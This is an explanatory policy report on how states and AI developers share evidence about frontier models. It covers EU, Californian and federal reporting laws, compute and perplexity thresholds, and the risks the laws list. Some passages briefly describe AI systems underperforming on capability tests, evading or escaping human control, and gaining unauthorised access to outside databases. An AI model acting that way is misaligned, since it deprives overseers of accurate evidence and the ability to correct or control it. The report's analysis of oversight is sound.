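# Frontier AI governance: how states and firms can share evidence about the capabilities and risks of the most capable models

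## What evidence exists about frontier models, and who holds it

Frontier AI governance covers the laws, agreements and company practices that deal with the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A small number of firms, called developers, train these models. Each developer knows far more than anyone else about what its model can do and where it goes wrong, because its staff built it, tested it and watch it in use. Governments are responsible for public safety but start with very little of this knowledge. The practical problem underlying most of the field is how to get evidence from developers to officials, and whether officials can rely on it.

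### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, so a model loses the label as more capable ones appear. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in July 2023 but no longer is. That month, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) set out promises by AI companies about models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and listed GPT-4 as one of the models to compare against.

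An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its protections hold. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet for biological risk. Anthropic ran "uplift" trials to see how much the model helped novices, checked whether it could automate parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions. The question set is the cheapest test to run and the easiest to compare across models, but the trials with people come closer to what an official wants to know.

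A safeguard is a measure that keeps a dangerous ability from doing harm. One example is extra training that makes a model refuse to help someone obtain a controlled pathogen. Others are outside the model, such as identity checks on customers and security for the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's controls.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do at set levels of risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. A model reaches this threshold if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, the promise also covers development, whether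 or not OpenAI plans to release the model. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and counted twelve companies with one by December 2025. All twelve policies describe protections for deployed models, but only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full ability in tests, which can otherwise make the model look weaker than it is.

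Three government bodies matter most. In the United States, CAISI, a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests models for national-security risks. NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that studies and tests advanced models so that officials understand the risks. The European Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce the EU AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says the office can use that power from August 2026.

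### Who holds what

| Kind of evidence | What it includes | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | Benchmark scores, trials with people, reports from experts who attack the model | The developer; outside testers, for the tests they ran |
| Training facts | Computing power, data, methods, plans for the next model | The developer; a cloud company knows about the computing it rents out |
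| Safeguard tests | Attempts to get past refusals, filters and weight security | The developer; outsiders who probe the released product |
| Records of internal use | Logs of what staff and automated agents do with the developer's models, including unreleased ones | The developer |
| Incidents | Harms, and near misses in which the harm did not occur | Victims, users and the press for visible harms; mostly the developer for near misses |

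When a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can run its own tests without asking anyone. NIST lists CAISI evaluations of two open-weight Chinese models in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The government still does not learn what data the models were trained on or what the developer's own tests found before release. To test a closed model before launch, a government needs the developer's cooperation or a legal power to demand access.

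Evidence about incidents is only partly public. The AI Incident Database, a public collection set up by the Partnership on AI, held more than 2,000 reports when Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. It covers tangible harms from systems already in use, but not near misses, known weaknesses or risks that a developer expects. Records of these would give a warning before someone gets hurt.

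### Why developers hold back

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that what developers know about their products remains largely proprietary, and that commercial considerations often make it hard for them to share how they build models and assess risks. Kolt and colleagues give more specific reasons for this reluctance. A description of a new capability, or a log of real incidents, can give competitors useful information. A firm that reports its failures while its rivals keep quiet suffers the reputational damage alone, so each has a reason to wait for the others. Collecting and writing up the material also takes staff time.

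Liability may be the hardest of these to fix. A disclosed test result can add to a firm's legal exposure, and Kolt and colleagues point out that a duty to disclose results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Rivalry leads firms to withhold evidence they already have, whereas liability can discourage them from producing it. A regulator that receives little evidence cannot easily tell whether the firm withheld it or never produced it.

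Developers have good reason to keep some evidence secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, or of a trick that defeats its refusals, is useful to an attacker. But a developer can also give this reason as an excuse, and outsiders who cannot see the material have trouble telling whether it is honest.

### Why governments may ask for the wrong things

Officials cannot ask for a test result if they do not know the firm ran the test. Kolt and colleagues give the EU AI Act as their example of regulators caught off guard, because its early drafts did not address foundation models, the large models trained on broad data that underlie most current AI products.

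They also say that a government body can use reports only if it has enough security to hold sensitive material, the technical competence to understand it, the authority and resources to act, and independence. Present arrangements fall short on several of these. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. It had no permanent leader in November 2026, and two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that this will soften findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate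 and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

A short-staffed agency can still demand documents. It will struggle to notice which document is missing.

### Four routes for evidence

Evidence can go to the public, to a government in confidence, from one firm to another, or from one state to another.

Developers usually publish evidence in a model report, which describes one model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. Any competent reader can then look for flaws in it, including readers the developer would never have chosen. But because the report is public, the developer leaves out whatever would help a rival or an attacker.

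Firms can share much more evidence with a government in confidence. Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, for instance, CAISI evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. The public then has to trust both the firm and the agency. That trust has come under strain in the United States. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August 2026, and the AP found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. However, NIST's news page does carry draft CAISI guidance, which is open for comment until February 2027.

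Firms have reason to warn each other about attacks on their models. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well work on another's, and a warning lets the second company fix the problem before anyone exploits it. But rivals are wary of sharing anything more, and outsiders learn of these exchanges only if the firms choose to include them.

Evidence shared between states matters most to countries with no frontier developer of their own, which have little else beyond what firms publish. Britain and the United States have gone furthest in joint work. NIST's page lists a joint exercise by AISI and CAISI, and an earlier joint test of a model before its release. An agency that received evidence in confidence cannot freely pass it on, so it may share a method or a conclusion without the underlying data.

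### From promises to a reporting duty and back

The first broad American attempt to open these routes was voluntary. On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made a set of commitments at the White House (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Eight more companies joined that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

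Several of the eight commitments dealt with evidence. The companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws. This testing would cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, and a model's capacity to copy itself. The companies also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety evaluations they had run, though they could leave out results on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. Finally, they promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information about emerging risks and attempts to bypass safeguards, working with governments "as appropriate". The text named no official recipient, deadline or penalty, and gave outsiders no way to check whether a firm had complied. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the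 same issues.

Regulation of a sort came quickly. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its text in the Federal Register (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, a law about securing supplies for national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models": broad models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make weapons. A model counted even if the developer had fitted safeguards against such use. The companies had to report, on a continuing basis:

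- their current and planned training activities, and how they protected them against attack;
- who owned and possessed the model weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done in response.

Until the Commerce Department set a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, so officials would not depend on developers alone for facts about training. The order was much less specific about the reports themselves. It required "information, reports, or records", and Kolt and colleagues remarked that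 this phrase left both precise content and form to later instruments.

President Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, and the White House notified Congress that March in *House Document 119-28* (2025). The federal reporting duty had lasted less than fifteen months. Executive Order 14409 has since brought back some of the revoked order's tasks in similar form. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the new order as expanding voluntary oversight without introducing licensing.

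### The 2024 proposal for responsible reporting

While Biden's order was still in force, Kolt and colleagues described in more detail what a reporting system might contain. Three of the ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, so the proposal partly reflects what people at a developer thought a developer could accept. Its main idea is to sort information by commercial sensitivity and send each kind to different people.

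Only government would receive facts about development and deployment, including a model's architecture, computing power and data, upcoming training runs, and the uses the developer expects. Information on risks and harms would go to government, other participating developers and independent experts. It would include evaluation results, incidents, near misses, and signs of dangerous abilities such as deception or finding software flaws. The same three groups would receive information on mitigations, including cases where a firm's own safety procedures failed or the firm did not adopt them. An incident report sent to rivals would therefore describe the hazardous use but leave out how the developer built the model. A new technique for making a model behave safely is harder to place because it is both a protection and a commercial advantage, and the proposal leaves open who should see it.

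Several protections address developers' reasons for withholding information. To discourage free-riding, developers would receive information only if they contributed some. Other firms and outside experts could receive reports without the developer's name, while trusted government bodies would see the name. Firms might pay a bond on joining and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith. A legislature that wrote the system into law could shield companies from liability arising from their reports and punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. The published version, by Kolt and colleagues, also describes how officials would respond to a report, which could include consulting specialists elsewhere in government, asking the developer for more information, running or commissioning further tests, or recommending changes to the rules.

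Anonymity looks like the weakest of these protections. The paper acknowledges that readers may be able to identify the developer from the evaluations it ran, which seems likely because there are so few frontier developers. The paper also leaves open whether a report should be due a set number of days before or after release, or when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk. It has no separate category for evidence about a developer's own use of a model it has not released, which is the one kind of evidence that outsiders have almost no other way to get.

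### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers who lack evidence still have to decide when to act. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this the evidence dilemma. Because AI changes so fast, acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the problem similarly and adds that evidence about new risks is often slow to emerge.

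The Carnegie report proposes a partial solution to the dilemma: laws designed primarily to produce evidence. Its model is California's SB 53, which passed in 2025 and has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The law relies on developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers public bodies to verify their claims. This is a reasonable answer to the first half of the dilemma, because a bad reporting rule does less damage than a bad rule about what firms may build. The second half has become more pressing. The report notes that models have now found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that were hypothetical not long ago.

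A reporting law only partly resolves the dilemma. It can discourage testing, as Kolt and colleagues warned, and legislators must decide which companies have to report at the outset, when they know least about them.

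## Deciding which models and developers are covered

A reporting law needs a test that developers can use to determine whether it applies to them. Ziosi and colleagues count the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. Lawmakers can base the test on the computing power used to develop a model, the model's capabilities, or the developer's size and spending. They can also leave the decision to an official. Most laws combine these tests, and the way a law combines them matters as much as the thresholds it sets.

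### The lines as they stand

The EU AI Act reserves its heavier duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the potential for large-scale harm. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. With the notice, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept this. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, considering factors such as the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users.

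California's SB 53 sets a compute threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations (National Law Review). The most demanding duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. An earlier draft set the figure at $100 million. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), the increase was one of several concessions to the bill's opponents, as was removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

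The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill dated July under Representative Jay Obernolte's name, keeps the 10^26 threshold and adds two tiers based on developer size. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Each tier carries all the duties of those below it, and only very large developers must hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety work. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Representative Lori Trahan released an updated text in November.

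Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. Under the order, which sets no compute threshold, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines how much cyber ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".

| Instrument | Compute line | Other tests | Who can move the line |
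|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption | Designation by the Commission below the line | The Commission |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in yearly revenue for the heaviest duties | The state legislature |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10^26 | $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending; $5 billion and $10 billion | An Under Secretary of Commerce, upwards only |
| Executive Order 14409 | None | Classified measure of cyber ability | The Director of the NSA |

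### How to work out a model's compute

A model's parameters are its weights, and a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. During training, running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

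Many current models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so the rule uses these "active" parameters. Take a model with 200 billion of them, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25

The model is at more than twice the European threshold, so its developer has to notify the Commission. It is at only 24% of the American threshold, so neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act applies to the developer if it has never started a larger training run.

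That calculation covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is trained to strengthen whatever led to good attempts. Suppose the same model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempts and the developer trains it on all of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token and training takes another six, so this stage adds 8 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.6 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 4.0 × 10^25.

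All three laws count the extra compute. The EU Act's recital 111 includes work meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the total is still less than half of the American threshold of 10^26. To exceed that threshold by adding only reinforcement learning, the developer would need about 47 trillion tokens of attempts, more than twice the amount of text in pretraining.

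Reinforcement learning is more likely to determine whether a model is covered near the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Pretraining a model with 60 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, and a moderate amount of reinforcement learning would take the total past the threshold.

A developer may discard most of the attempts and train only on the best ones. The FRONTIER Act's definition does not settle whether the discarded attempts used "computing for" reinforcement learning. The natural reading is that they did, since the developer could not have found the good attempts without them, but a firm close to the threshold has a reason to read the words differently.

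### Frontier models below the American line

In December 2026 Anthropic showed how poorly the threshold of 10^26 operations now fits the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, in many cases far less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, gave the same figure on social media, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so there is no uncounted stage of training that would put these models over the threshold.

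Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who estimates the size of training runs from chips and prices, had put the Opus 4 models much higher, at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, he revised that down to perhaps a quarter as much pretraining compute. He still thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models are probably above the threshold. If a careful outsider can be wrong by a factor of three or more, a regulator should not expect to catch an unreported model by estimating its compute from public information.

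The first consequence for the laws is that they can cover a firm without covering all its models. A single training run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer under SB 53, so if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic is covered. But the law requires a report on a new model only if it is a frontier model, which the law defines by compute alone. Anthropic could therefore release a model that leads the field without having to report on it, if the model was trained with compute below the threshold.

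SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both apply their financial tests only to firms that have already crossed the compute threshold. A company that kept every training run below that threshold would therefore have no obligations under either, however much it earned or spent. This now looks like a drafting mistake, but it was a reasonable choice when people expected each new frontier model to need far more compute than the last.

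Better training methods make the gap wider. Nesov guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 cut the compute a model needs to about a third, so a model that once needed 3 × 10^26 operations would now need about 10^26. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to review the threshold at least every two years and to take such advances into account. But the July text only allows the threshold to be raised, so an official who concluded that dangerous models now need less compute could not lower it.

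California can lower its threshold only by passing another law. Section 22757.14 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Kaplan's disclosure came four weeks before the first deadline.

### Why keep compute at all

Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the department should aim for a definition that lets a developer tell early, ideally before training, whether the law will cover it. The test should also be simple and verifiable by people other than the developer.

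Compute does well on the first two. A developer plans a training run in advance and knows roughly how many operations it will take, whereas nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The same number applies to every kind of risk, including those that nobody has thought to test for. A model also cannot lower its compute figure by underperforming on purpose, as it might lower its score on a test of its abilities. Outsiders struggle to verify the figure, but an auditor with access to the developer's logs, or a cloud company that rented out the chips, can check it quite well.

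The best defence of compute as a first filter is that it only has to pick out the developers who should run tests and show someone the results, not identify dangerous models. Including a developer unnecessarily creates some paperwork, while missing one can leave officials with no evidence at all. This is a good argument for a low threshold with a way for developers to be exempted, which is roughly what the EU has. It is a much weaker argument for a high threshold with no way to include developers who fall below it. A Claude model that used a fifth of the compute set by the American threshold would not be covered there, but would be at twice the European threshold.

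A low threshold also requires more firms to count their training compute, notify regulators and argue about whether they are covered, including some whose models are well behind the frontier. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues for the opposite approach and values the clear, narrow scope that SB 53 gets from its compute and revenue thresholds. But it concedes that the law's definition of a frontier model could be better.

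Developers can stay under any compute threshold by stopping training just short of it, or by improving their data and methods instead of using more compute. Good engineers would make those improvements anyway, so a regulator could hardly call them evasion.

### Measuring what a model can do

Capability tests can be used to include efficient models that a compute threshold would miss and exclude large models that lack dangerous capabilities. However, the results are available only after the developer has trained the model. They also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full capabilities, and a developer that wants its model to stay below the threshold has a reason to make less effort.

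Executive Order 14409 applies this approach to cyber ability. Because the measure is classified, developers will find it harder to train a model to score just under the threshold, but outsiders cannot see where the threshold is or check whether the NSA applies it evenly. Developers depend on the government to share assessments "as appropriate". The measure covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model under the order. Since developers choose whether to bring a model in for assessment, the threshold applies in practice only to firms that cooperate.

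In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general measure. Developers would compare their models by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity, also called the loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures as a first step. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he suggests "common limits" that developers would not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

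Pachocki wants to use log-perplexity to slow development down, but a legislature could also use it to decide which models a reporting law covers. One large advantage over compute is that log-perplexity reflects better training methods. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A law that counted only training operations could miss a good part of a sevenfold acceleration like this one.

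Kaplan replied with Anthropic's loss curve and some objections. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes current models capable. He also thinks loss is easy to game and expects a limit on it to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own.

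OpenAI's models support the first objection. Lorica notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for general capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A law that used perplexity alone would have treated those models as nearly the same, although the later ones could do far more.

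Comparing firms is also difficult because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first scores 0.70 per token and the second scores 0.56, which makes the second look much stronger. Davidmanheim thinks Anthropic's models would look too close to any limit for this reason. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the difference.

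Deliberate cheating is harder to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a capable model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives no probability to a letter that occurs in the test text. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but there are probably subtler ones, and some changes to training might be either gaming or honest engineering. So they want competent auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out hidden ability. They favour the proposal on balance, and think a third party could easily prepare a shared test text.

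Kaplan's worry about incentives matters less for a reporting law than for a limit, because a developer that crosses a coverage threshold has to file paperwork, whereas one that crosses Pachocki's line would have to stop. A model's perplexity is available as soon as pretraining ends and could reasonably serve as a second trigger alongside compute, but it cannot replace tests of the finished model.

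### Covering the firm instead of the model

If dangerous models no longer need record amounts of compute, legislators could cover the companies that spend the most on building them. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They would apply the rules based on a developer's characteristics, such as very high spending on AI research, rather than those of its models.

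A firm's staff, security and research habits affect every model it makes, including those it never releases. Once a law covers the firm, nobody has to decide whether the latest version is a new model or whether it used enough compute to be covered. Accountants can check whether a firm meets a spending test, and a listed company publishes much of the information they would need. The FRONTIER Act makes the test harder to avoid through accounting choices by including affiliates' spending and counting money whether the firm records it as a current expense or an investment.

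However, officials can learn little about a particular model from its developer's spending. A rich company may spend billions on AI without making anything dangerous, while a small one may make something dangerous cheaply. *California SB 53* (2025) warns in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and it calls for further legislation.

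Revenue is a poor test for a different reason: it measures sales. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to reach the large tier. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, although its work might be as risky as any other developer's and outsiders would know less about it. SB 53 has the same weakness. A legislature that wants a size test would do better to use spending alone.

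A proposed California ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, uses a wider set of criteria. Its measures of scale include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or in revenue from AI products, training compute above 10^26, and more than 500 employees in AI work. A firm must also control an AI system above a capability threshold, which a new state commission would define (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). That requirement brings back all the difficulties of testing, but only for a small number of firms.

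The debate is partly about what the law is for. A firm-level test suits duties that apply to the whole organisation, such as publishing a safety framework. Requiring reports on individual models' abilities also calls for a rule about which models to cover. It is probably most sensible to cover a firm if it passes either a compute or a spending threshold, and then require reports on its most capable models regardless of how much compute each one took. California may go further. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow.

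### Leaving the decision to an official

Any fixed test will miss some models that should be covered, so it helps if a regulator can also add models by name. The European Commission could use this power on a model that has unusual abilities despite being trained with little compute, or on one that many European businesses rely on. A developer cannot avoid this power by training a model with slightly less compute.

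Officials can only designate a model they know about, and the firm often does not have to share the evidence that would justify designation until after the decision is made. Lobbying is the obvious way to manipulate designation decisions, and an agency with few staff may never use the power. The EU AI Act makes the Commission's decisions somewhat easier to check by listing criteria and letting a developer ask for reassessment after six months. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's reasoning can stay secret.

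### Cases that fit badly

Unreleased models are the most serious of these. 机器之心 describes three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026, that appear in Kaplan's charts. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude on sale. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover a developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run, and the FRONTIER Act also covers a large developer's internal use. However, the report on a new model is due only when the developer deploys it. Most of the EU's duties depend on placing a model on the European market, and recital 97 excludes some purely internal uses. A company could therefore use its best model for research for months before it had to give anyone a report on it.

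Fine-tuning raises the question of whose compute to count. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, a model's total includes the original training run and whatever "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If this is read literally, a start-up that slightly adjusts someone else's 10^26 model might have made a frontier model of its own. Under the money tests, it would be exempt from the heavier duties but not the basic ones. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines are clearer. They generally treat a company that modifies a model as the developer of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. For the 200-billion-parameter model above, a third of the pretraining compute is 8 × 10^24.

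Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, avoids compute thresholds much more easily. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens and a 20-billion-parameter student trains on them. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 operations. Generating the tokens adds 2 × 10^24 if it is counted as synthetic data production, but the total is still about a quarter of the European threshold. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. A capability test, or designation, would handle distilled models better than any count of operations.

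Open-weight models are the easiest to check, because anyone can count the parameters and developers often publish the number of training tokens. They are also the hardest to control, because thousands of people can change a model once its weights are released, and officials cannot learn what those people have done from a rule aimed at the original developer. The EU exempts open-source models from some duties, unless they pose systemic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing a model's weights may count as a "substantial modification", which requires a new risk assessment.

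The EU Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and the FRONTIER Act covers entities operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", so both can cover foreign developers. But an American official would struggle to verify how much a Chinese laboratory had spent or how many computing operations it had used. A laboratory that gives its weights away and earns little may also fall below the revenue thresholds, even if American companies build products on its model.

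Compute thresholds don't account for systems of many agents. They count the operations used to train a model, so a thousand copies working together for a month count the same as one copy answering a single question, even though the group may be able to do things that one copy cannot. Testers can evaluate the whole system, including its tools, but a coverage rule based only on the underlying model requires nobody to do so. Covering the firm would at least make someone responsible for the whole system.

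## Deciding which risks to report on

Developers covered by a law will test first for the risks it lists, and may never test for any others. European and American lawmakers have written quite different lists.

### The main lists

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk broadly, as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the European market. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model.

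Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice as one way of showing that they comply with the AI Act. The code names four risks that every signatory must assess. The first is that a model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks easier or more destructive. The second is cyber offence, which covers large, sophisticated attacks on computer systems. The third is loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The fourth is harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do.

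Signatories also have to look beyond these four. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they list possible risks, using sources such as incident reports and AI Office guidance, and write detailed scenarios for each systemic risk they identify.

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use the term "catastrophic risk" instead. Both define it by the number of victims or the cost of the damage, and by a closed list of ways the model could be involved. Executive Order 14409 is even narrower and covers only cyber capability.

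| Instrument | Risks it names | Size of harm | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | CBRN attacks; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation | No fixed number | The developer must look for them |
| SB 53 | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; cyberattacks and serious crimes without human oversight; evading control | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Outside the definition |
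| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | As in SB 53, but with cyber weapons added, and the help must not be publicly available | As in SB 53 | Outside the definition |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capability | None; a classified measure of capability | Outside the order |

A propaganda campaign that swung an election could be a systemic risk in Europe, but would not be a catastrophic risk under either American text. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack in which a criminal directs the model at each step seems to fall outside the law, however much damage it does. The FRONTIER Act narrows this gap by including cyber weapons among the weapons a model might help someone develop.

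### The FRONTIER Act's definition, part by part

The bill's definition, in the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". It sets a number for the size of the harm but not for its probability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that its model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is an expected toll of ten deaths. Companies could disagree about whether that risk is material or remote, and the definition does not settle which is right.

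The risk can arise from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. A developer therefore cannot exclude a danger just because the model is unreleased or the danger comes from theft of the weights.

The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, a phrase the bill does not define. "Contribute" suggests that the model need not be the only cause, so the harm can still count if a terrorist supplies the motive, money and laboratory. "Materially" excludes trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in an attacker's notes. The phrase could be read strictly, to mean that the harm would not have happened without the model, or more loosely, to mean that the model made the harm noticeably more likely, faster or worse. The looser reading fits the wording better. It also suits a reporting law, since a developer can test whether a model speeds up an attacker but can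 hardly prove that an attack would have failed without it.

The harm must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data probably counts, but a fall in share prices does not. The exact threshold matters less for weapons than it appears to, because no laboratory test can distinguish a model that could help kill 40 people from one that could help kill 60. It matters more for fraud and cyberattacks, where dollar losses accumulate.

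All of this harm must come from a "single incident". If an AI agent defrauds 600,000 people of $2,000 each, the total loss is $1.2 billion, but the fraud could count as one incident or 600,000. An earlier federal draft, released in June by the bill's sponsor and Representative Trahan, avoided this problem by leaving out the single-incident requirement found in the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July text restored the requirement.

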